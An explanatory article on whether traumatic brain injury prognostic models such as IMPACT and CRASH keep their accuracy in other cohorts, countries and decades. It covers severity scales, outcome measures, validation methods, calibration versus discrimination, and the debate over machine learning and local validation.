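# Do prognostic models for traumatic brain injury work in other cohorts and countries?

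## The injury, the patient cohorts and how a forecast is scored

Traumatic brain injury (TBI) is damage to the brain from an outside force, such as a fall or a road crash. Between 50 and 60 million people sustain one each year, costing the world economy around US$400 billion, according to Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury*. Outcomes range from full recovery within weeks to death within days, and doctors find it hard to tell early on how a patient will do. A prognostic model is a formula that converts facts from the first hours or days, such as the patient's age, level of consciousness and brain scan, into a probability of death or lasting disability. Researchers fit the formula to a group of patients whose outcomes they already know, called the development cohort. Doctors then want to apply it to patients in another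 hospital, country or decade, where the probabilities may no longer be right.

### Grading the injury

Traumatic brain injury covers very different kinds of damage. A blow can bruise the brain tissue (a contusion), cause bleeding outside the brain's tough outer membrane (an epidural haematoma) or beneath it (a subdural haematoma), spread blood over the brain's surface (a traumatic subarachnoid haemorrhage) or tear nerve fibres deep inside (axonal injury). Many patients have several of these. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (Muehlschlegel, Rajajee and colleagues, 2024) names this variety as one reason outcome is so hard to predict.

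Doctors first grade the injury with the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), a bedside test of consciousness. They score how readily the patient opens their eyes (1 to 4 points), speaks (1 to 5) and moves (1 to 6), and add the three scores. A total of 3 means the patient does not respond at all, and 15 means the patient is fully alert. Totals of 3 to 8 count as severe injury, 9 to 12 as moderate and 13 to 15 as mild. Some models use only the motor score, which ranges from 1 for a patient who does not move at all to 6 for one who obeys commands.

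The score is hard to use on patients who cannot speak because they have a breathing tube, or who may not move because they are sedated. This is common among the worst injured. In CENTER-TBI, a large European study, 44% of the intensive-care patients had a breathing tube in place when they reached the emergency room, as Steyerberg, Wiegers and colleagues (2019) report in *Case-mix, care pathways, and outcomes in patients with traumatic brain injury*. For such patients the hospital has to use a score from before the sedation, or an estimate.

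The labels can also be misleading. In the same study, 36% of the patients who went straight to intensive care had a "mild" injury by the GCS. Of those admitted to an ordinary ward, nearly all had a "mild" injury, yet 53% had not fully recovered six months later. Experts convened by the US National Institutes of Health have therefore proposed replacing the three grades with a fuller description, called CBI-M, that combines clinical signs, blood markers, imaging and modifiers such as age and medical history. Pisică and colleagues tested it on European and American patients in 2026. The models that have been tested the longest predate CBI-M and rely on the GCS.

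A second sign of severity is whether the pupils narrow in bright light. A pupil that no longer does so can mean that swelling or blood is pressing on the brainstem or the nerve to the eye. Models usually distinguish patients with two, one or no reacting pupils. Few patients have none (6.6% in the CENTER-TBI core study), but this is a strong predictor. Muehlschlegel and colleagues reviewed the main clinical predictors for their guidelines, and the absence of a reaction in both pupils at admission was the only one they rated even "moderately reliable" for counselling families, provided that drugs or an eye injury did not explain it.

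The third source of information is computed tomography (CT), an X-ray scan that shows bleeding and swelling. Many studies sort the scans with the Marshall classification. Class I scans show no visible injury, and class II scans show limited damage. In class III, the fluid spaces at the base of the brain are compressed, and in class IV, the brain has shifted more than 5 mm to one side. Classes V and VI are for large masses of blood or bruised tissue that surgeons have removed (V) or left in place (VI). Pisică and colleagues used the first scan, while CREACTIVE, a European study of intensive-care units, recorded the worst scan of the first 48 hours, so the same patient could have a higher Marshall class in one dataset than in the other.

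### Measuring the outcome

Outcome is usually measured on the Glasgow Outcome Scale–Extended (GOSE), an eight-level scale that trained staff complete from an interview or a questionnaire, typically six months after the injury. Level 1 is death and level 2 is a vegetative state. Levels 3 and 4 are severe disability, in which the person depends on others for some part of daily life. Levels 5 and 6 are moderate disability, and levels 7 and 8 are good recovery. The older Glasgow Outcome Scale (GOS) has only five levels because it does not split severe disability, moderate disability and good recovery into lower and upper halves. More than 90% of high-quality randomised trials in TBI have used one of the two scales, according to *A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems*.

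Most models predict which side of a cutoff a patient will fall on, rather than the exact GOSE level. Researchers commonly use two cutoffs. The first separates death (GOSE 1) from survival (GOSE 2 to 8), and the second separates unfavourable outcome (GOSE 1 to 4) from favourable outcome (GOSE 5 to 8). The second cutoff loses a lot of information, since a patient who dies and one who lives at home with some daily help both count as unfavourable. It is also nearly useless for mild injuries, where the open question is whether the patient reaches level 8.

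Studies that use the same scale can still measure outcome differently. Postal questionnaires cannot distinguish a vegetative state from lower severe disability, so CENTER-TBI merged levels 2 and 3. Assessors can score the effect of all the patient's injuries or of the brain injury alone, and *Contribution of Extracranial Injuries to GOSE Scores after Traumatic Brain Injury TBI* uses data from patients scored both ways. Some patients are also lost to follow-up. Steyerberg and colleagues had no GOSE assessment at all for 705 patients, 16% of their cohort, and left them out of the outcome analysis.

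The number of deaths counted also depends on when patients are assessed. Dijkland, Retel Helmrich and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Prediction after Moderate and Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, followed 1,742 CENTER-TBI patients with a GCS of 14 or less. Of these, 266 had died by day 14 and 394 by six months. About a third of the deaths therefore came after day 14, when some models and registries stop counting.

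### What the forecasts are for

The most serious use of a forecast is in talks with families. Roughly 80% of deaths after moderate or severe TBI follow a decision to withdraw life support in the first two weeks, Muehlschlegel and colleagues write, and many come within 72 hours. The share of deaths that follow withdrawal ranges from 0 to 96% across European centres. Families decide largely on what doctors tell them to expect. An overly gloomy forecast can lead to the death of someone who would have recovered, and an overly hopeful one can prolong a life that the patient would not have wanted. Under the guidelines, doctors may use the IMPACT and CRASH models, two families of regression models from 2008, in these talks, but should call the result "an objective estimate only, subject to considerable uncertainty".

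Trial designers use forecasts to choose patients and to balance the treatment groups. They also use the predictors to correct for chance differences between the groups. For this correction, Retel Helmrich, Lingsma and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic Research in Traumatic Brain Injury*, advise refitting the model on the trial's own patients, so the original formula need not be accurate for them.

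Comparisons of hospitals or countries depend much more on the formula. The analyst adds up the predicted risks to get an expected number of deaths and divides the observed number by it. *Characteristics, management and outcomes of patients with severe traumatic brain injury* (Wiegers, Trapani and colleagues, 2021) reports this ratio for three regions, using an IMPACT model. For death at six months, it was 0.86 in the Australian state of Victoria, 0.82 in the United Kingdom and 0.76 in the rest of Europe. The differences between regions could easily be due to chance, as Victoria had only 107 patients and an interval from 0.49 to 1.23. All three ratios are below 1, meaning that fewer patients died than the model predicted. Care may have improved since the IMPACT patients were treated, or the model may have been too pessimistic for these patients from the start, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish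 between the two. Hospitals also make this kind of comparison in routine audits, and the American College of Surgeons encourages them to use the IMPACT calculator when they review their quality of care, according to *The aggressiveness of neurotrauma practitioners*.

Forecasts have had less influence on treatment. Retel Helmrich and colleagues note that clinicians have not found the models useful for deciding how intensively to treat a patient. Prediction rules have become common for the smaller decision of whether someone with a mild injury needs a CT scan.

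### Where the data come from

The IMPACT and CRASH models grew mainly out of clinical trials. In a trial, researchers assign treatments at random and admit only patients who meet set conditions. IMPACT (International Mission for Prognosis and Analysis of Clinical Trials in TBI) pooled eight trials with three observational studies. CRASH (Corticosteroid Randomisation After Significant Head injury) was a single very large trial of steroid treatment. Three quarters of its patients came from low- and middle-income countries, and 21% of those patients died within 14 days, against 16% in high-income countries. Trials yield careful, standardised records, but Retel Helmrich and colleagues warn that their entry rules produce a narrow selection of patients, and that not everyone agrees to take part.

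In a cohort study, researchers enrol patients as they arrive, record the care that each hospital gives anyway, and follow the patients up after discharge, without assigning any treatment. The CENTER-TBI core study and its American counterpart, TRACK-TBI, are both cohort studies. Yue, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe TRACK-TBI in *Performance of the IMPACT and CRASH prognostic models for traumatic brain injury*. OzENTER-TBI was a small Australian study that followed the CENTER-TBI plan. CREACTIVE enrolled only intensive-care patients, in seven countries, including Italy and Israel. *Hospitals with and without neurosurgery* (Giugni, Gamberini and colleagues, 2021) used CREACTIVE to compare hospitals with and without brain surgeons.

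Cohort studies also select their patients, though less strictly than trials do. TRACK-TBI took a convenience sample, meaning patients whom its staff were able to enrol, and excluded prisoners, pregnant women and people whose other injuries were not survivable. Studies with similar entry rules can still enrol different kinds of patients. CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI both required a clinical diagnosis, arrival within 24 hours and a reason for a CT scan. Pisică and colleagues found that the median age was 50 in the European cohort and 38 in the American one, and that 23% of the Europeans and 15% of the Americans had severe injuries. At six months, 25.5% of the Europeans and 15.3% of the Americans had an unfavourable outcome. Much of that gap must reflect who entered the two studies, so it is weak evidence about the quality of care on either continent.

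A registry collects basic hospital data on many more patients than a detailed cohort study does, usually without individual consent, and stops at discharge. The European CENTER-TBI registry ran alongside the core study, so Steyerberg and colleagues could check how typical the core patients were. On the wards, core patients were younger than registry patients (median age 53 against 64) and more often had an abnormal CT scan (49% against 36%). Among intensive care patients, 15% in the core study and 19% in the registry died in hospital. A sister registry in China used the same data format. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Clinical characteristics and outcomes in patients with traumatic brain injury in China* and name the lack of follow-up after discharge as its main limitation.

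MIMIC and eICU are two American databases of routine electronic records from intensive-care patients with all kinds of illness. They were not designed for research on brain injury, and researchers identify brain-injured patients by diagnosis codes. The records cover vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, with many repeated measurements, but they don't include GOSE scores.

| Source | Kind | Years | Place | Patients | Who is in it | Outcome |
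|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT database | 8 trials, 3 observational studies | 1984–1997 | Several countries, mostly outside North America | 8,509 | GCS 3–12 | Death and GOS at 6 months |
| CRASH | Trial | 1999–2004 | Worldwide | 10,008 | Adults, GCS 3–14, within 8 hours of injury | Death at 14 days; GOS at 6 months |
| CENTER-TBI core study | Cohort | 2014–2017 | 18 countries, Europe and Israel | 4,509 | All severities, within 24 hours, CT needed | GOSE at 6 months |
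| CENTER-TBI European registry | Registry | 2014–2017 | Europe and Israel | 22,782 | All severities, CT needed, including patients sent home | Death in hospital |
| CENTER-TBI China registry | Registry | 2014–2017 | China, 52 hospitals | 13,138 | Admitted patients, CT needed | Survival at discharge |
| TRACK-TBI | Cohort | 2014–2018 | United States, 18 level I trauma centres | 2,552 | Age 17 and over, within 24 hours, CT done | GOSE at 2 weeks and 3, 6 and 12 months |
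| OzENTER-TBI | Cohort | 2015–2017 | Victoria, Australia, 2 centres | 198 | Intensive care within 24 hours | GOSE at 6 months |
| CREACTIVE | Cohort | From 2014, for 5 years | 7 countries, 83 intensive-care units | 8,179 | Intensive care, all severities | GOSE at 6 months, by telephone |
| MIMIC | Hospital records | From 2001 | One hospital in Boston | Tens of thousands, all illnesses | Intensive care | Death; no GOSE |
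| eICU | Hospital records | 2014–2015 | United States, 208 hospitals | Over 200,000 stays, all illnesses | Intensive care | Death in hospital; no GOSE |

Each source can only test forecasts of the outcomes it recorded, which are shown in the last column. Testing a forecast of disability at six months requires a dataset with follow-up, so the Chinese registry, although large, can only test forecasts of early death. Models built on MIMIC or eICU can likewise only forecast early death.

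### On whom the model is tested

A model nearly always looks good on its own development cohort, because fitting adjusts it to chance patterns in that group as well as real ones. This is called overfitting. Internal validation uses only the development data to estimate how much overfitting inflates the model's measured performance. In bootstrap resampling, for instance, researchers draw many random samples from the cohort, with some patients repeated and others missing. They rebuild the model on each sample and measure how much worse it does on the full cohort than on that sample. This corrects for chance but can't show how the model would perform in other kinds of patients, because every sample comes from the same hospitals and years.

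In internal-external cross-validation, researchers fit the model on all but one centre or study, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each in turn. The omitted patients differ from the others by more than chance, because they had different doctors and perhaps a different health system. But centres within one project share a protocol and a data form and enrolled patients in the same decade, so this is an easier test than a wholly separate study.

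External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place, time or study. Retel Helmrich and colleagues call it the stronger test, and distinguish temporal validation on more recent patients from geographic validation elsewhere. The IMPACT developers cross-validated their models across their own studies, then validated them externally on the CRASH trial. The number of patients also matters. The Victoria cohort had 107 patients and a death rate of about a quarter, so its result depends on about two dozen deaths.

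### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the c-statistic. When the outcome is death, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

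Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 30% each, about 30 of them should die. To summarise this over a whole cohort, statisticians convert each risk p into odds, p/(1 − p), take the logarithm, and fit a straight line:

log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Researchers first estimate a with b held at 1, which gives the calibration intercept, also called calibration-in-the-large. An intercept of zero means the predictions are right on average, a negative value means they are too high, and a positive value means they are too low. Researchers then let b vary to obtain the calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is the usual sign of overfitting, and a slope above 1 means they are not spread out enough. With a slope of 0.5 and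 a at zero, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of 67%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 33%. A straight line can miss a curved relation, so careful researchers also plot observed rates against predicted risks. Yue and colleagues found that the relation was not linear in some subgroups of TRACK-TBI patients.

A model can do well on one of the two properties and badly on the other, as an example shows. Suppose a hospital has 300 patients, of whom 100 have a true risk of death of 80%, 100 of 50% and 100 of 20%, and a model predicts each risk exactly. It predicts 150 deaths, 150 patients die, and the AUC is 0.77. Now suppose the model halves the predicted odds for every patient. A risk of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and half of that is 2 to 1, or 67%. Likewise, 50% becomes 33% and 20% becomes 11%.

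The order of the patients has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.77. The slope is still 1, but the intercept rises from 0 to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The model now underestimates the risk of death, which a study that reported only the AUC would miss. Doctors who relied on the model would tell a family that the chance of death is one in three when it is one in two. The model predicts 111 deaths and 150 occur, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 1.35, so an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the hospital loses a third more patients than it should.

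The AUC can also change when the forecasts are accurate. In the accurate model's example, removing the 100 patients with a 50% risk raises the AUC to 0.80, because the remaining patients are easier to tell apart. Keeping only those 100 lowers it to 0.5, although the model still gives each of them the right risk. Case mix, the make-up of a group by age, severity and other predictors, therefore affects the AUC directly. Dijkland and colleagues allowed for this by also calculating the AUC expected from the case mix alone if the model's coefficients were correct for the new patients.

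Muehlschlegel and colleagues graded models on both discrimination and calibration. They called a model "reliable" for counselling families if it had an AUC above 0.8 and no evidence of miscalibration in external validation. A "moderately reliable" model needed an AUC above 0.7 and could have some miscalibration. They gave this second grade to all five versions of the IMPACT and CRASH models.

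## Three answers to whether prognosis transfers

Researchers have given three broad answers to whether a TBI model will work somewhere new. Some hold that a few facts known at admission predict outcome in much the same way everywhere, so a simple model that uses them needs only occasional correction. Others think today's models use too little information, and that flexible algorithms with many more variables will predict better and still transfer. A third group doubts there can be a general answer, because a model's accuracy depends on where and when it is used. The groups overlap a good deal. For example, the methodologist Ewout Steyerberg has co-written papers in support of each answer.

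### A few strong predictors

The IMPACT and CRASH models use logistic regression, which gives every predictor a fixed weight and adds the weights up. The simplest IMPACT model, called the core model, has three predictors:

log-odds of death = constant + (weight × age) + (weight for motor score) + (weight for pupils)

The constant sets the overall level of risk, and the weights determine how patients rank against each other. If only the constant is wrong for a new country, perhaps because more patients survive there, the ranking is unaffected and an analyst can correct the model by changing one number. If the weights are wrong too, the model can rank patients less accurately, and correcting it requires much more data.

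The weights do seem to carry over, which supports this answer. Dijkland, Steyerberg, Hester Lingsma and colleagues re-estimated the IMPACT weights in CENTER-TBI patients, who were about 20 years older than the original patients and were treated decades later. Most of the weights were similar, although low blood oxygen and subarachnoid bleeding no longer raised the risk significantly. Age, level of consciousness and pupil response contributed most to ranking patients by risk, while scan and laboratory results added relatively little. The team concluded that the models had "stood the test of time". They also found substantial errors in the predicted risks, strongly recommended adjusting the models to local conditions, and advised against using them to decide an individual's treatment.

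Gravesteijn, Nieboer and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning algorithms performed no better than regression models*, gave the same 11 predictors to regression models and to four algorithms that were more flexible, including a neural network. Flexible algorithms can represent curved effects, and interactions in which the effect of one predictor depends on another, but here they had no clear advantage. This suggests that the main predictors have independent, roughly linear effects, which would help explain why simple models hold up.

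The same authors object to large models on practical grounds. Hospitals define and record clinical variables differently, and even use different units, so a model with more than about 50 predictors is hard to test elsewhere. The authors still want to add blood markers, imaging and genetic data to the present list of predictors, provided that each new predictor contributes a lot.

### More variables from more centres

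Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality prediction in severe traumatic brain injury*, think such comparisons give flexible algorithms too little to work with. They built models using 54 variables, including the cause and place of the injury, scan findings and emergency procedures, from 2,804 patients with severe injuries in the Chinese CENTER-TBI registry. They then tested the models on 1,113 patients in the European registry. Their best algorithm, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

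With all 54 variables, XGBoost ranked the European patients more accurately than regression or the simplest IMPACT and CRASH models did. Ordinary logistic regression became less accurate as the team added variables. With only six variables, the methods performed about equally. Wu and colleagues conclude that, in large datasets, flexible algorithms can extract information that regression misses.

This claim covers transfer between continents, but only for death in hospital. The paper reports a minimal gain over regression and attributes this to the lack of laboratory results and detailed scan data. It also describes the model as specific to current practice, because it uses emergency treatments as predictors.

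In *The leap to ordinal*, Bhattacharyay, Milosevic and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on data from the CENTER-TBI core study to predict the chance of reaching each level of the GOSE, using up to 1,151 variables from the first 24 hours in intensive care. They advise making models "wider" (more variables) rather than "deeper" (more network layers), because extra variables improved the predictions but extra complexity did not. This agrees with Gravesteijn and colleagues on the choice of algorithm. Adding eight well-chosen variables to the IMPACT predictors achieved about half of the improvement. With the full set of variables, the predicted risks of the better outcomes were too extreme.

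A follow-up by Bhattacharyay, Caruso and colleagues (2023), *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome*, added records from the rest of the intensive-care stay and updated the forecast every two hours. Most of what the model could explain came from information available at admission. The researchers built it to study how patients' conditions change, and they "strongly advise against" using it for clinical prediction. Both studies used only CENTER-TBI patients, and the researchers warn in both that the models may reflect European recruitment and care practices. The studies are evidence that more variables help within one cohort, but this answer's evidence on transfer to other cohorts comes from Wu and colleagues.

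### Accuracy in one place at one time

Three papers from outside TBI research make the case against general answers, and they ask for different things.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues give three reasons why a model that performs well in one new cohort may not perform well in others: patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time.

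On differences between patients, they cite a model that predicted death in hospital from COVID-19. Across 24 cohorts from 16 countries, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. In a further cohort, the likely range for that figure was 23 to 189. A single validation study could therefore have found that the model predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

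Their starkest example on measurement is an algorithm that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with similar age, pain and other personal traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the algorithm's apparent accuracy seems to have come from how the hospital handled its patients. Predictions can also get worse when a new hospital records a predictor more carefully than the original one did, because the old weight no longer fits.

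Change over time is clearest in EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk did not steadily decline over those years. Using a model can also make its predictions wrong, since doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the outcome.

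Van Calster and colleagues still want more external validation at many sites, followed by a local check before a model is used, and then monitoring and updating. They object to journals requiring one external validation with every new model, because researchers may then report whichever result looks good. Steyerberg (2024) repeated the main point in a keynote lecture, citing the substantial variation in performance between settings as the reason.

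Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, question whether a model needs to work elsewhere. They imagine a hospital that successfully uses an algorithm to spot patients at risk of a contagious gut infection. A partner hospital adopts it and gets poor results because it lacks the first hospital's policy of restricting antibiotics, but that failure gives the first hospital no reason to stop using the algorithm.

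Futoma and colleagues argue that demanding one model for every site often produces mediocre performance everywhere, because local practice carries a lot of predictive information. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts those deaths is largely predicting which patients' treatment doctors will stop. This is especially true of TBI, where most deaths follow such decisions and the rates vary enormously between centres. Futoma and colleagues still require a model to keep working on new patients in its own hospital, and they want its users to understand why it works. Their argument for local models does not cover research into the causes of disease, where local habits should not influence the result.

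Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, go furthest. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital would adjust the model with the data collected, start using it, and retest it at intervals. Their main reason is that many models use what they call operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

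The three papers imply different advice for a hospital considering a TBI model. Van Calster and colleagues would look for results from many other hospitals, followed by a local check. Futoma and colleagues could accept a model that had never worked anywhere else if it performed well on the hospital's own new patients. Youssef and colleagues would give results from elsewhere little weight compared with the hospital's own repeated tests.

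Nigam Shah, one of Youssef's co-authors, accepts the first answer in some cases. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he says that models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone. For other models, he suggests that hospitals share the method and each build their own version. Age and pupil reactions are close to pure biology. Glasgow Coma Scale scores are less so, because hospitals differ in whom they sedate and when.

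### Common ground

All three groups expect to update their models, and they agree on much of which predictors matter in TBI. Wu and colleagues found that, of 54 variables, XGBoost relied most on the coma score, age and pupils, as in the older models. EuroSCORE behaved much as the defenders of simple regression would expect: it still ranked patients well, but its predicted risks became less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues report the same pattern for models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, and say that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking.

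### Points of disagreement

If ranking is what usually transfers, that may be enough for a trial that only needs to sort patients into risk groups. It isn't enough for a family that hears a percentage. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that badly calibrated predictions can mislead doctors and harm patients. Dijkland and colleagues support using the IMPACT and CRASH models to judge quality of care, partly because the models rank patients well. They also recommend adjusting the models locally, and this use is harder to defend without that adjustment, although even uncorrected predictions allow comparisons between hospitals with similar patients.

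Another dispute is whether the algorithm or the population matters more. Gravesteijn and colleagues found that performance varied far more between study populations than between algorithms. But their comparison used only 11 predictors, so it can't rule out the benefit that Wu and colleagues claim for flexible algorithms with many variables. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive-care patients in general, found that models of low and medium complexity transferred better between hospitals than highly complex ones.

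The groups disagree more sharply about intensive-care records, because these reflect so many of doctors' decisions. In the 2023 neural network, for example, drugs to prevent blood clots pushed the forecast towards a better outcome. Bhattacharyay and colleagues think this is mostly because doctors give these drugs to patients with a lower risk of bleeding in the brain. In a hospital that gave them to nearly everyone, knowing that a patient had received them would add little to the forecast. Those who want richer models see such records as the obvious next source of information, whereas Futoma and Youssef would expect them to be useful locally but unreliable elsewhere.

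Researchers have also not agreed on what causes miscalibration. Dijkland and colleagues found fewer deaths than the IMPACT models predicted but about as many unfavourable outcomes, which may mean that more patients now survive with disabilities. They explain the larger CRASH model's errors by a shift of the brain to one side, which was more common in CENTER-TBI than in the CRASH trial but no longer predicted a worse outcome, so the model may have added risk where there was none. Changes in recording could also contribute. In CENTER-TBI, 45% of the patients used to test IMPACT had the lowest motor score, compared with 16% in the original data, and some of them may have been sedated rather than more badly injured. The remedy depends on the cause, since better survival requires a new constant in the model, a predictor that has lost its effect requires a new weight, and a change in recording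 requires a common definition.

Finally, it is unclear whether hospitals can do the repairs themselves. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. The CENTER-TBI patients used to test IMPACT came from 59 centres over three years, an average of about 20 patients and 6 deaths per centre. Hospitals treat more patients than they enrol in studies, but many would probably still need years to reach 100 deaths. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. The intensive-care study also found that simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex ones developed elsewhere.

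Neither remedy helps much in regions where hospitals keep few usable records. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that repeatedly leaving such regions out of the data may entrench global health inequality. CRASH has separate versions for low- and middle-income countries, but Dijkland and colleagues could not test them because nearly all the CENTER-TBI centres were in richer countries.

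## How the IMPACT and CRASH models performed in Europe and the United States

Steyerberg, Mushkudiani and colleagues (2008) presented the IMPACT models in *Predicting Outcome after Traumatic Brain Injury*, and the MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators (2008) presented the CRASH models in *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*. Each team tested its models on the other's patients. Both chose predictors that a hospital can record within hours of the patient's arrival. Researchers have since tested the models on many new groups of patients, including the CENTER-TBI and TRACK-TBI cohorts. The models have mostly ranked these patients by risk as well as they did the original ones, but they have often predicted more deaths than occurred.

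| Version | Predictors | Patients in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT core | Age, GCS motor score, pupils | 8,509 |
| IMPACT extended | Core predictors, low blood oxygen, low blood pressure, Marshall class, traumatic subarachnoid bleeding, epidural haematoma | 6,999 |
| IMPACT laboratory | Extended predictors, blood glucose, haemoglobin | 3,554 |
| CRASH basic, high-income countries | Age, total GCS, pupils, major injury outside the head | 2,294 |
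| CRASH CT, high-income countries | Basic predictors, pinpoint bleeding, closure of the fluid spaces, subarachnoid bleeding, midline shift, haematoma not removed | 2,030 |

The IMPACT and CRASH models both predict unfavourable outcome at six months. The IMPACT models also predict death at six months, while the CRASH models predict death within 14 days. The CRASH patient numbers in the table are for the prediction of death.

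### How the IMPACT models work

Steyerberg and colleagues began with 26 possible predictors and kept those that contributed most to the forecast and were recorded in enough of the 11 studies. The larger models were developed using data from fewer patients because many studies lacked the extra measurements. Only four studies had recorded both glucose and haemoglobin.

The team also published the models as a points score, which shows how they work. Take a 35-year-old who bends the arms abnormally in response to pain (a motor score of 3) and has two reacting pupils. The patient gets 1 point for age, 4 for the motor score and none for the pupils, a total of 5. The core model converts the total into a risk of death:

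L = −2.55 + 0.275 × points

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A score of five points gives L = −1.175 and a 24% risk of death. Each additional point multiplies the odds of death by about 1.32 (e^0.275). The equation for unfavourable outcome has the same form, with an intercept of −1.62 and a coefficient of 0.299, and gives this patient a 47% risk.

If the patient also had low blood oxygen before admission, and the scan shows a large mass of blood and subarachnoid bleeding, the score rises by 5 points. The extended model, which has its own constants, then gives much higher risks, at 40% for death and 66% for unfavourable outcome. Moderately abnormal glucose and haemoglobin add another 4 points, but each point counts for less in the laboratory model, so its risks are almost the same, at 40% and 69%.

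Patients whose scans showed an epidural haematoma did better than similar patients without one. Steyerberg and colleagues suggest this is because surgeons can often remove the blood in time, and the brain beneath it may have little damage.

The weights in the score come from all the studies that recorded the predictors, but the constants come from one international trial of the drug tirilazad. The team chose this trial because its rates of death (25%) and unfavourable outcome (41%) seemed typical. In the whole database, the rates were 28% and 48%. The score's overall level of predicted risk therefore depended on the team's judgement of what was typical around 1990.

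The developers warned that their predictions might be too pessimistic for current patients, because trauma services, scanning and intensive care had improved. They had no direct evidence of this, and when they applied the same entry rules to all their studies, the more recent patients had not clearly done better than the earlier ones.

### How the CRASH models work

Several predictors had different effects in richer and poorer countries, so the CRASH team fitted separate equations for each. The models that doctors would use in Europe or the United States are therefore based on only the 2,482 patients from high-income countries, out of 10,008 enrolled in the trial.

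In the basic model for those countries, age makes no difference up to 40. After that, each decade multiplies the odds of death within 14 days by 1.72. Each point lost on the GCS multiplies the odds by 1.24, and a major injury elsewhere in the body multiplies them by 1.53. One unreactive pupil multiplies the odds by 2.57, and two by 5.49. A 60-year-old with a GCS of 6 therefore has about seven times the odds of death of a 40-year-old with a GCS of 10, if their pupils and other injuries are the same (1.72² × 1.24⁴ ≈ 7).

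The model treats the GCS as linear from 14 to 3, which fits the data well except at the bottom of the scale. Across all countries, 60% of patients with a score of 4 died within 14 days, but only 51% of those with a score of 3 did. The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators suspect that hospitals recorded a score of 3 for some sedated patients whose injuries were less severe than that score implies.

The CT model adds five scan findings. Closure of the fluid spaces at the centre or base of the brain has the largest effect on early death, multiplying the odds by 4.46. A shift of the brain across the midline is next, multiplying them by 2.77. Both estimates are imprecise because only about one in ten patients in the high-income countries had each finding. The confidence interval for midline shift runs from 1.82 to 4.21, so even in the original data its true effect could have been much smaller than its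 weight in the model.

### The first tests, on each other's patients

Before testing the models on outside data, Steyerberg and colleagues left out each IMPACT study in turn. The core model's AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, depending on which study they left out. It was above 0.80 in the three observational studies and lower in the trials, where strict entry rules had made the patients more alike and so harder to tell apart.

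They then tested the models on 6,681 CRASH patients who had a GCS of 12 or less and a known outcome at six months. The core model had an AUC of 0.78 for both death and unfavourable outcome. CRASH had no data on blood oxygen, blood pressure, epidural haematomas or laboratory results, so they could test only a reduced version of the extended model, which had an AUC of 0.80 for both outcomes.

The CRASH patients did worse than the models predicted. The steroid tested in the trial increased deaths, but the gap remained among patients who received the placebo. It largely disappeared among patients from high-income countries, so the predicted risks were about right for those countries around 2000.

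The CRASH team also had to compromise, because the IMPACT data did not include deaths by day 14, injuries outside the head or pinpoint bleeding. The team removed the last two, which were predictors, refitted the models on CRASH patients, and tested only the forecast of unfavourable outcome. The basic and CT models both had an AUC of 0.77, somewhat below the 0.81 and 0.83 in the original high-income patients. The accuracy of the predicted risks was excellent for the CT model and lower for the basic one.

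Of the five models, only the IMPACT core model was tested in its published form in this exchange. Nobody had yet tested the CRASH predictions of early death or the IMPACT laboratory model on patients other than those used to develop them.

### A decade of mixed results

*Prediction of outcome after moderate and severe traumatic brain injury* (Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues, 2012) was the first large comparison of the IMPACT and CRASH models, covering 9,036 patients in five new datasets. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, according to *Prognosis in moderate-severe traumatic brain injury in a Swedish cohort* (Rostami, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2021). A model with an AUC of 0.81 is clearly useful for ranking patients by risk, but one with an AUC of 0.65 wrongly ranks about a third of pairs of patients with different outcomes.

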